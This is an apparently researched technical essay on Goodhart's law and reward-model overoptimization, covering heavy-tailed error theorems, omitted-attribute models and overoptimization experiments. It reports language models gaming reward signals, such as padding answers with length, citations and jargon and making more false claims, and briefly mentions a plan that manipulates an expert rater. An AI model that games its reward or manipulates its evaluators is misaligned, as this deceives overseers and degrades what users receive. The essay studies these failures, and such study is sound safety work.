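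Suppose the base model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, and take c = 10. A model that scores above 1,000 once in 100 responses has a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the base model. One that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses has a divergence of about 0.0003, and its average M is still higher than the base model's by at least about 10. If the base model's scores instead exceeded x with probability e^(−x), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

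A further theorem shows that when G is light-tailed, a model very close to the base model in KL divergence must have nearly the same average G. So if the error is heavy-tailed and G is light-tailed, some models have an enormous average M with almost no penalty and almost no gain in G. Neither theorem assumes that the error is independent of G. But if the two are independent and both light-tailed, the average G of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty.

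These theorems prove that bad models exist but don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think M and the KL divergence will more likely both grow, in which case G may grow too. If developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value, they think G will likely end up near its starting level. They also note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the effect.

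Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the prediction by making a reward heavy-tailed on purpose. They trained a small language model with a KL penalty on scores from a reward model, after raising those scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, stood in for the goal. With the transformed scores, M generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. (Another penalty, based on Rényi divergence, avoided the collapse.)

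Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so best-of-n would have picked the same responses. Gui and colleagues note that, in general, best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank. A heavy tail in the scores can therefore ruin training with a KL penalty, where the size of the score matters, without affecting best-of-n. How well best-of-n does depends on whether the top-ranked options are good.

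### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for high-scoring text, and concluded overall that the scores are consistent with light tails.

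They measured the distribution of M, but the theorems on selection concern the error. They argue that a light-tailed M strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since two heavy-tailed parts would have to cancel to give a light-tailed sum. That seems reasonable. The sample size is a more serious limit, because 30,000 draws give little information about scores that occur once in a million. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of options can certify what happens when someone searches a larger set. A small heavy-tailed component can leave the observed results almost unchanged and still eventually determine the outcome.

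Later work mostly agrees with the finding. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a normal curve across various prompts and models, even when the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined proxy scores instead, for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and found clear departures from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

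Gui and colleagues come closest to testing the consequence directly. They used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, from four language models on five tasks with known correct answers. The top-ranked responses were rarely worse than average, and only in code generation. With 32 responses, though, best-of-n reaches only about the top 3%.

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal, hard optimization should keep helping. Yet earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against small reward models eventually made results worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in those experiments had them, but they think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the goal. If so, the theorem about heavy-tailed errors does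 not explain the best-known case of overoptimization in language models.

### Correlation among the top options and the expected goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model but mainly study the correlation between M and G within the top fraction α of options. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing M further is useless for the goal (correlation near zero in the top group) and strong when it does harm (negative correlation).

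This correlation can fall while the expected goal rises. Take a normal G with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal error, with an overall correlation of 0.9:

| Options selected | Correlation within the group | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top 49% | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| Top one in a million | 0.36 | 4.5 |

The correlation falls because the selected options have almost the same M, so their remaining differences in G are mostly unrelated to M. M is a poor guide to which member of the top group is best, but belonging to the group is still strong evidence of a high G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that for normal distributions this correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). They regard this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

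If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation drops to exactly zero beyond some threshold, and the expected G stays constant. With a power-law error, the correlation becomes negative. When such an error exceeds a large value, the average excess is proportional to that value. An option with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so if it passes, it tends to do so by a wider margin. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to options with lower G.

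A negative correlation means that raising the threshold further will lower the expected G, though it may still be far above average. In the earlier example with the power-law error, M and G are negatively correlated among options that score at least 20, but the average G of those options is 8.7, compared with 5 for a random option.

The results also depend on the tail of G. If both G and the error follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options goes to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for a uniform G and a log-normal error, but their calculations suggested that G rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warned that the numbers might be unreliable. A later theorem by Gui and colleagues implies that any such second rise must eventually end, with G returning to its average.

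El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from their power-law result. Selecting a smaller fraction of options than α = √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G across all options. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 supports selecting only about the top 48%, and 0.99 about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is best read as a warning only about bounded goals with power-law error. If the error is normal and the correlation is 0.9, following the rule gives an expected G of 0.7, while selecting the top 1% would give 2.4. Even with power laws, the rule can be far too strict. In one of their examples, where both G and the error follow power laws, following it would mean stopping at about the top 0.4%, but the strong effect appears only at about the top one in four million. In the earlier example with power-law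 error, it would mean stopping at the top 17%, though the top one in 2,300 still averages 8.7.

### What changes when the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which critics consider implausible. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the expected value of G. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation between M and G among the top options goes to zero but the expected value of G still goes to its maximum. It is weak if the expected value stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it goes to its minimum.

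The normal case is therefore benign. However, the newer labels differ from the older ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treated a bounded goal that falls back to its average under a power-law error as an example of the strong law, but it is only weak under the newer definitions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when both the goal and the error are light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. Jointly normal quantities illustrate this. If G and the error have a correlation of r, the expected G for a given M is

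E[G | M = m] = m × (1 + rε) / (1 + 2rε + ε²)

The relation is still a straight line, but with a different slope. It slopes downward only if rε is below −1, and then M would be negatively correlated with G from the start, so nobody would have chosen it as a measure. Dependence between the goal and the error can matter more when the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of this case in which overoptimization occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is.

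The light-tailed result does not hold for every kind of dependence between G and the error. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which G is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the measure is exact for all the best options. But exact options that score 10 are so rare that nearly all options with that score are mediocre ones with large errors. As M increases, the expected G tends to 1, because within the noisy range an option with a G near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.) If all options had the same normal error, the expected G would grow without limit.

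If the noise is greatest for the worst options, selection can make outcomes worse. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal but its variance depends on a bounded goal G, a hard enough search ends at whichever value of G has the largest variance, even if that is the lowest possible value. In their simulations, this made best-of-n worse than random choice within 512 draws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected G of the selected options goes to minus infinity. The error in their case averages zero and has the same variance for every value of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse.

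El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user's tastes drift toward whatever it has already shown them. M and G both estimate the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but M is calculated as if the user were much less prone to this drift. Across the candidate algorithms, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest M had a G of 986, while the highest G was 56,539. The gap between M and G appeared to be heavy-tailed, but it came entirely from how much M underestimated the user's susceptibility, with no random noise.

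## The view that the break comes from what the measure leaves out

On this view, the break occurs because the measure omits something people care about, and the omission makes little difference until someone optimizes the measure hard. For a while, a school can raise its test scores by teaching better, without cutting sport or music. Once teaching has improved as much as it can, the school can raise scores further only by taking hours from sport and music, which the scores do not count.

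Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The goal depends on several attributes of the world, only some of which affect the measure. People want more of every attribute, but all the attributes draw on a shared budget.

### A worked example

Suppose the goal has two attributes, a and b, and the measure covers only a:

G = √a + √b

M = √a

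The budget is 10, so a + b can be at most 10, and neither attribute can be negative. At the start, a is 1 and b is 5, which leaves 4 units of the budget unused. An optimizer then maximizes M within these limits.

| a | b | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.73 | 3.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Until a reaches 5, the optimizer draws on the unused budget. Since b stays at 5, G = M + 2.24, and the goal rises one for one with the measure. After that, every unit added to a has to come from b, so G = M + √(10 − M²). The goal ends at 3.16, slightly below where it started.

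This is a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, with a break point at M = 2.24, and a budget limit is enough to produce it. Unlike in their formula with constants, G does not jump at the break, but the effect of raising M changes. Just before the break, a small gain in M raises G by the same amount. Just after it, the same gain adds almost nothing to G, and by a = 9 it lowers G by twice the gain in M.

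Tests with a between 1 and 5 would show a perfect correlation between M and G. At the start, b supplies more than two-thirds of the goal, but it stays constant during those tests, so the results would not show that it matters.

### The theorems and their assumptions

In the general model, the goal G depends on L attributes of the world, and the measure M covers J of them, where J is less than L. G is continuous and rises with every attribute, and M is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, determines which states of the world are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimizer changes the world gradually and eventually pushes M to its highest possible value, or upward without limit if there is none.

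Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the measure, and so raise M, which means the process would not have settled.

That result alone does not imply any harm, because an omitted attribute might matter very little. Their main theorem concerns how low G can go. It uses the condition that, ignoring the floors, the affordable states with G of at least u form a compact set for every level u. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either is unaffordable or has G below u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete measure can bring G down to any level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low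 enough.

An example in the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* helps show why the floor matters. Let G = x + y and M = x, with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. However small y becomes, x cannot exceed 4.32. If the floor for y is 0, the optimizer ends with x = 4.25 and G = 4.25. If the floor is −10, it ends with x = 4.32 and G = −5.68. It gives up ten units of y to gain 0.07 in x because M does not include y. Lowering the floor further would make G fall without limit.

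Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness. The main one is diminishing returns, which means that the value people get from an attribute, per unit of budget spent on it, must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows. Each attribute must also contribute to both the goal and the cost separately from the other attributes, and raising an attribute must always cost at least some minimum amount.

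They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the measure. As the system increases the measure, the goal rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens if the measure includes any other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The state that scores highest on the measure has the two measured attributes at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

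Omitting attributes from the measure does harm because the optimizer can trade them away for gains in the measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer has to hold the omitted attributes fixed, and the other attributes contribute to M as they do to G, every gain in M is an equal gain in G.

### Objections to the model

Neth points out that the main theorem establishes only that G would fall if some floor were low enough, not that it will actually fall. In Neth's example with a floor of 0, optimizing raises G from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at x = y = 2, but lowers it for someone who starts at x = y = 3, where G is 6.

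The compactness condition is also too strict, since it excludes every goal that has a lowest possible value. Optimization can still do harm with such a goal, as in the square-root example, where G cannot go below zero.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. When this holds, optimization that runs to completion leaves people worse off than they started. The square-root example barely meets the condition, because G starts at 3.24 and cannot exceed 3.16 once b is zero. If b had started at 4, G would have started at 3.00 and ended higher. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it does show that in a real case one would have to find out whether losing the omitted attribute entirely would outweigh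 any possible gain in the measure.

A more basic objection is that the model doesn't allow for good things supporting each other, as they often do in reality. Every attribute uses up budget, so once the budget runs out, more of one thing means less of another. Suppose instead that a is a firm's output, b is its workers' health, and the most the firm can produce is b(10 − b)/5. Output is zero if the workers have no health, and it peaks at 5 when b is 5. A manager who maximized output alone would keep b at 5, so leaving health out of the measure would lower G only slightly, to 4.47 from a best possible value of about 4.70.

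I think this objection narrows where the theorem applies but doesn't remove the worry, because the mutual support may hold only over a certain range. If the firm could replace its workers with machines, output would no longer depend on the workers' health, and the manager would have no reason to protect it.

A measure can also fail when it omits nothing. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study measures that rise with every attribute people care about but weigh the attributes differently from how people do. If a state is bad for people, and no attribute can be raised there without lowering another, some measure of this kind leads the optimizer to that state. In the square-root example, M = 3√a + √b would lead to a = 9 and b = 1, where G is 4.00. Raising the weight on √a from 3 to 10 would lower G to 3.46. Leaving out an attribute is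 the limiting case of giving it too little weight.

### The 2022 overoptimization experiments

The best-known measurements of a goal that rises and then falls come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the goal, G.

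They generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of these for checking and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The score from one smaller model was the measure, M. They then optimized a language model's responses for M, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked how G changed.

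G rose at first and later declined while M continued to rise. Two curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, so it says how far optimization has moved the responses. G(d) is the average gold score at that distance, on a scale where the original model scores 0. The coefficient α sets how strongly G rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization eats into the gain. Both were fitted to the data, and they differ between the two methods. (The second curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

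For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Drawing 1,000 responses therefore gives a d of about 2.4, and drawing 60,000 gives about 3.2. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, G peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws. It returns to zero when d is 5, but that would take about 200 billion draws.

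Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Why they blamed extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues reached their explanation partly by elimination. Independent, normally distributed noise would not have made G fall as M rose, so either the noise was of another kind or something else caused the fall.

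M rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret α as how much of that rise G shares at first. They attribute the part G does not share to regressional Goodhart. They expect β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the responses away from those the reward model was trained on.

Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization produces longer and longer ones. Beyond some length the extra text no longer improves the answer, but the score keeps rising. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models give very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. They also compare the failure to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. A reader's time is one such attribute, and it hardly matters while all the answers are short.

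The explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments isolates it. Heavy-tailed independent error could also make G fall after a peak, but only back to the average for a random response, which is 0 on their scale. A gold score clearly below 0 would therefore show that independent error was not the whole cause. The illustration suggests that best-of-n may need an impractical number of draws to reach such a score.

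Their design also cannot measure the loss of anything the gold model leaves out, because that model defines the goal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as persisting across reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization (which trains on preferences without a separate reward model) and selection among finished responses.

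Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found such a break with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks a response against. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions and graded it throughout with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

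The most direct evidence about omission comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To separate mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself, they trained a medical model with an accurate judge in some runs. Three leading language models then compared the medical model's responses before and after training. These models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

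On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on whether a response contained something, and less than 9% was on whether its claims were true or unwanted material was absent. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

This is close to the answer-length example, with the neglected qualities identified. It also resembles the case of wrong weights, since the rubrics gave correctness little weight. But the evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline. Overall quality also fell more than twice as far when they trained with a less accurate judge, so gaps in the rubric were not the only problem.

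Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, come closer to such a test. They also found that some aspects of quality systematically declined as the total rubric score rose. When they recovered missing aspects from a general preference signal and added them to the reward, the responses generally improved. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that adding scores for several attributes makes reward models harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts. We would expect both results if omissions cause part of the decline.

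In 2022, Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons used in training. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log m) by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, log m fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the finding that it is slow.

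The accompanying theory attributes the limit to missing information about particular responses, which can cap the gain even if the measure covers every attribute that matters. Comparisons give no information about responses that never appear in them, so a finite set of comparisons can support only a finite gain, however hard anyone optimizes.

The shape of the curve also varies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished responses. Depending on the conditions, the goal can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then improve.

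*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer legal questions became less accurate in the first tenth of training, while the measure rose. Its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 44% to 33% over three checkpoints. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points. Since the decline began so early, it did not require an extreme value of M. The result is therefore weak support for extremal Goodhart, though it is a clear case of a bad measure.

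### Why low training error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on data like the data it was trained on. After optimization, the important quantity is regret, which is the G of the best available option minus the G of the option the optimizer chooses. Low error on such data guarantees low regret only under a demanding condition.

1. The optimizer chooses the option with the highest M, so the chosen option's M is at least as high as that of the truly best option.
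2. Since M = G + error, the regret can be no larger than the sizes of the errors on those two options added together.
3. Let ε be the average size of the error on the training distribution, and suppose every option has a probability of at least p there. The two errors together can then be no larger than ε/p.
4. The regret is therefore at most ε/p.

With four equally likely options and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.04. With a million equally likely options, the same average error gives a limit of 10,000, which guarantees nothing if G runs from 0 to 1. A low average error ensures a good result only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest option the optimizer could choose. If some options never occur in training, p is zero and no training error, however low, ensures a good result.

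Cross and colleagues prove a related result by counting disagreements. Suppose the world has N possible states, and G is below its ideal value of 1 in all of them. A measure that disagrees with G in a single state can still lead an optimizer to the worst state, so ruling this out requires a disagreement rate below 1/N, which means perfect agreement. If people regard some states as ideal, the measure generally has to be wrong about all of those and one more to lead the optimizer to the worst state. In a continuous world, no test that tolerates any disagreement can rule this out, because a measure can have a high, narrow spike at the worst state.

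Their example is a railway junction with two trains, each of which can go straight or turn. People value the four outcomes at 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 if only the second train turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A measure that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one of the four states, yet an optimizer using it would choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and an error in one of them could be enough to make the optimizer choose a bad outcome.

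The same junction shows that an omission is not always dangerous. A measure that counts the delay from each turn but leaves out collisions would give the crash a value of 0.2, since the delays are worth 0.2 and 0.5. That is far too high, but it is still the lowest of the four scores, and an optimizer would send both trains straight on. An omission does harm only if raising the measure leads toward states where the omitted thing matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared budget ensures that it does.

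These results show that a bad measure can pass a test, but not how often training produces such a measure. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked measure as "not particularly natural". Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Training error can be a useful guide in practice, but it is not a guarantee.

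Where a reward model's errors fall may matter more than their average size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives curves for reward models that are wrong in different parts of the range. If the errors are among the best responses, results look acceptable while the KL divergence is small but collapse as it grows. Training works well if the model ranks the best responses correctly.

Some errors in the measure are even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a mediocre response that the model gives more often than the best one. Training on accurate scores can first make the mediocre response more common, which delays progress toward the best. A measure that wrongly scores the mediocre response as bad avoids this delay, so the goal rises faster than if the developers had optimized it directly.

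## Whether regime change differs from tail divergence

Any regime change can be described as measurement error. If the error is defined as the measure minus the goal, then M = G + error is true of every option, with or without a break. In the comments under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a co-author called this split "more of a notational or definitional choice" than an assumption. In Manheim and Garrabrant's two-piece formula, the error is −x up to the break point and −y above it. On this view, a regime change is an error that depends on the region, and tail divergence is the case in which the error has the same distribution everywhere.

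Wadlow's case supports this view, since his disorder can count as a rare, large error of the kind that dominates among the very tallest people, much as heavy-tailed error dominates among the highest scores. The claim that other causes take over at the extremes could mean either that a new process starts there or that selection has made an existing, rare process common there.

The case for treating regime change and tail divergence as two phenomena is that M = G + error, where M is the measure and G is the goal, can describe a regime change only after it has happened. If the error can be anything anywhere, the equation fits a sound measure, a broken one, and one that gets better at the extremes, so predicting anything requires an assumption about the error. The theorems on tail divergence mostly assume that the error is independent of G. This lets someone who has studied the errors on ordinary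 options draw conclusions about the errors on extreme ones, an inference that fails in a regime change.

### Three worlds that agree at moderate values

Suppose that G follows a standard normal distribution and that the ordinary error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Consider three worlds that share this starting point:

- In the noise world, nothing else happens.
- In the rare-error world, one error in 1,000 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.
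- In the break world, all errors are ordinary, but G drops by 10 for any option with M above 4.

The table gives the expected G of an option with a given score.

| World | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 5 | M = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Rare error | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Break | 1.6 | 3.2 | −6.0 | −5.2 |

At M = 2 the three worlds match to one decimal place. The overall correlations between M and G are 0.89, 0.86 and 0.89, so the correlation is slightly higher in the world with the worst outcomes than in the rare-error world.

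In the rare-error world, a high score can involve either an ordinary error or a rare one. The expected G is 0.8M if the error was ordinary, but only M/101 if it was rare, because almost all of the score is then error. Ordinary errors are 999 times as common, but they seldom produce very high scores. The two cases are equally likely at about M = 4.8, and at M = 6 the rare error is about 170 times as likely. The relationship between M and G therefore appears to break down between M = 4 and M = 6, although the same process generates every option.

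Someone who knew which world they were in would stop at about the same score in the rare-error and break worlds, because expected G peaks at about M = 4.1 in the first and at 4 in the second. Going past the peak is much worse in the break world. In the rare-error world, the expected G of an option with a positive score never falls below 0, the average for an option picked at random, whereas in the break world it falls to −6.8 just past the break.

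The rare error is a mixture of two normal distributions, so it is light-tailed and only resembles a heavy tail over this range. Expected G falls to about 0.07 near M = 6.6, then rises by about 1 for every 101 points of M. It would pass its earlier peak only at M of about 300, which no search will find. The theorem about light-tailed errors holds, since G eventually rises without limit, but anyone searching between M = 4 and M = 6 would lose nearly all the G they had gained.

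### What a tester could find out

In 10,000 random options from the rare-error world, about ten have a rare error. About eight of those errors exceed 2.5 in absolute value, which is five times the ordinary standard deviation. An ordinary error is that large less than once in a million options. Since the errors do not depend on G, they are equally likely in good, bad and middling options.

A tester could also detect the rare errors from the scores alone, without knowing G for any option. About one option in 3,600 scores above 6 in the rare-error world, compared with one in 25 million in the other two.

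Options that score 4 or less provide no evidence of the break, by the same likelihood-ratio argument. With these numbers, 10,000 random options would probably include one or two above 4, so the comparison is fair only if the tester never sees such options. In the rare-error world, a tester limited to the same scores would still find four or five large errors in 10,000 options. Most of these would make M far too low, though, and the tester would have to assume that large errors in the other direction are about as common. If the rare errors only raised the score, the tester could expect to find about one.

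Scoring an option again is another way to tell the worlds apart. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant suggests using one measure to choose an option and a second, with independent errors, to estimate how good it really is, much as researchers set aside data for testing. If an option first scored 6, a fresh score would average about 0.1 in the rare-error world, which would make the mistake obvious. It would average 4.8 in the noise world, and also in the break world if the second measure missed the same drop, even though the option's true worth there would be −5.2.

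A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post argues that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out a heavy tail, but that true independence is very hard to achieve because people who rate something separately still tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging would not remove mistakes that all the raters share, just as it does not remove the drop in the break world.

Eliminating all measurement error would make M equal G in the noise world and the rare-error world, but in the break world an option with a score of 6 would still be worth −4. This seems a good reason to treat regime change as a separate problem from tail divergence, even if the same equation covers both.

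### The dispute over independence

Whether real measures resemble the rare-error world or the break world depends partly on whether their errors are independent of the goal. A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the assumption of independence implausible. The reviewer writes that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure behaves differently in different domains. For example, a smiling face normally indicates a happy human, but it wouldn't in a world with many more lifeless copies of human faces than humans.

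The reviewer's other example is an expert who judges proposals for making AI systems safe. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to a proposal's quality, but it would be no guide at all if the proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer does not expect this effect to act like independent noise.

One of the post's authors uses nearly the same example to defend the independence assumption. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a known safety problem, make it better and raise its rating, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, only raise its rating. Features that raise the rating enormously, such as by tricking the rater into typing a very large number, probably have little effect on how good the plan is. The author calls independence reasonable for a toy model but accepts that it probably fails in real life.

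The two sides disagree about whether the cause of the largest errors also affects the goal. The author's argument is plausible for tone and vocabulary, which can make any plan look better, but less plausible for manipulation. A system with a good plan has little need to trick the rater, so plans that trick the rater are likely to be worse than average, and the largest errors will occur at low values of G.

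Another commenter asked where independence would come from. If a complex system undergoes only small disturbances, a linear approximation works well, so it is natural for errors to be additive, roughly normal and independent of the goal. But strong optimization takes the system out of the range where the approximation works. When the commenter asked whether the argument was circular, the author denied assuming the conclusion but admitted choosing independence partly because more realistic assumptions made the proofs harder. The author still thought the result useful, because errors are sometimes approximately independent and the basic reasons behind the proof extend to other cases.

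Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result no worse than not optimizing. One of the authors replied that extremal Goodhart was "overall more important" but was not what they were trying to model. To get outcomes worse than average, they would have had to assume something about how the error depends on the goal, and they could not think of a simple assumption.

### Dependence without a break

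An error can depend on the goal without a regime change, and the dependence can help as well as harm. A commenter on the same post proposes distributions in which options of equal probability lie on ellipses, as in normal distributions, but with heavier tails. One way to produce them is to give each option its own scale, S, and multiply both its G and its error by S. With the noise world's proportions, an option with a score of M then has an expected G of 0.8M whatever its scale, so the expected G is 0.8M overall, however heavy the tails are. Large errors are common among the top scores, but they occur with large values of G.

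Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which dependence has the opposite effect. G is exponential with a mean of 1, so its worst possible value is 0, and options with lower G tend to have larger errors. In one version of their model, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, and options whose error exceeds x have an average G of 1/x². Among options that score above 20, the average G is about 0.0025. As selection gets stronger, this average approaches 0.

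Doing worse than a random choice is therefore not proof of a regime change. This model does not change at any particular value of M. A tester could also see the problem in ordinary data, since a quarter of all options have errors above 2, and those options have an average G of only 0.25.

In this family of cases, G falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error from a lighter-tailed distribution is stronger evidence of a low G. The theorems for independent errors would lead one to expect the reverse. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their reassuring result for light tails in the case where the goal and the error are jointly normal, which is a much narrower condition than both being light-tailed.

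### Working out the light-tailed counterexample

The counterexample in which the measure is exact for all the best options first appeared in a comment on Thomas and Kwa's post. The expected G of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as the commenter thought.

Only options with G between −1 and 1 have an error in this example, and it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Among these noisy options, the relative probability of each value g at a score of m comes from multiplying G's standard normal density by the density of the error that would be needed:

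e^(−g²/2) × e^(−(m − g)²/8)

Dropping the part that does not involve g leaves e^(mg/4 − 5g²/8). The term mg/4 makes higher values of g more likely, and its effect grows with m. At M = 20, a noisy option is about eight times as likely to have a G near 1 as a G near 0.5. At M = 100, it is about 170,000 times as likely. Exact options with such scores are too rare to matter.

| M | Expected G, error only when G is between −1 and 1 | Expected G, same error for all options |
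|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

Anyone who followed the expected G only up to M = 4 would think the guess of 0 was right. Beyond M = 4, the expected G rises again, but it never exceeds 1.

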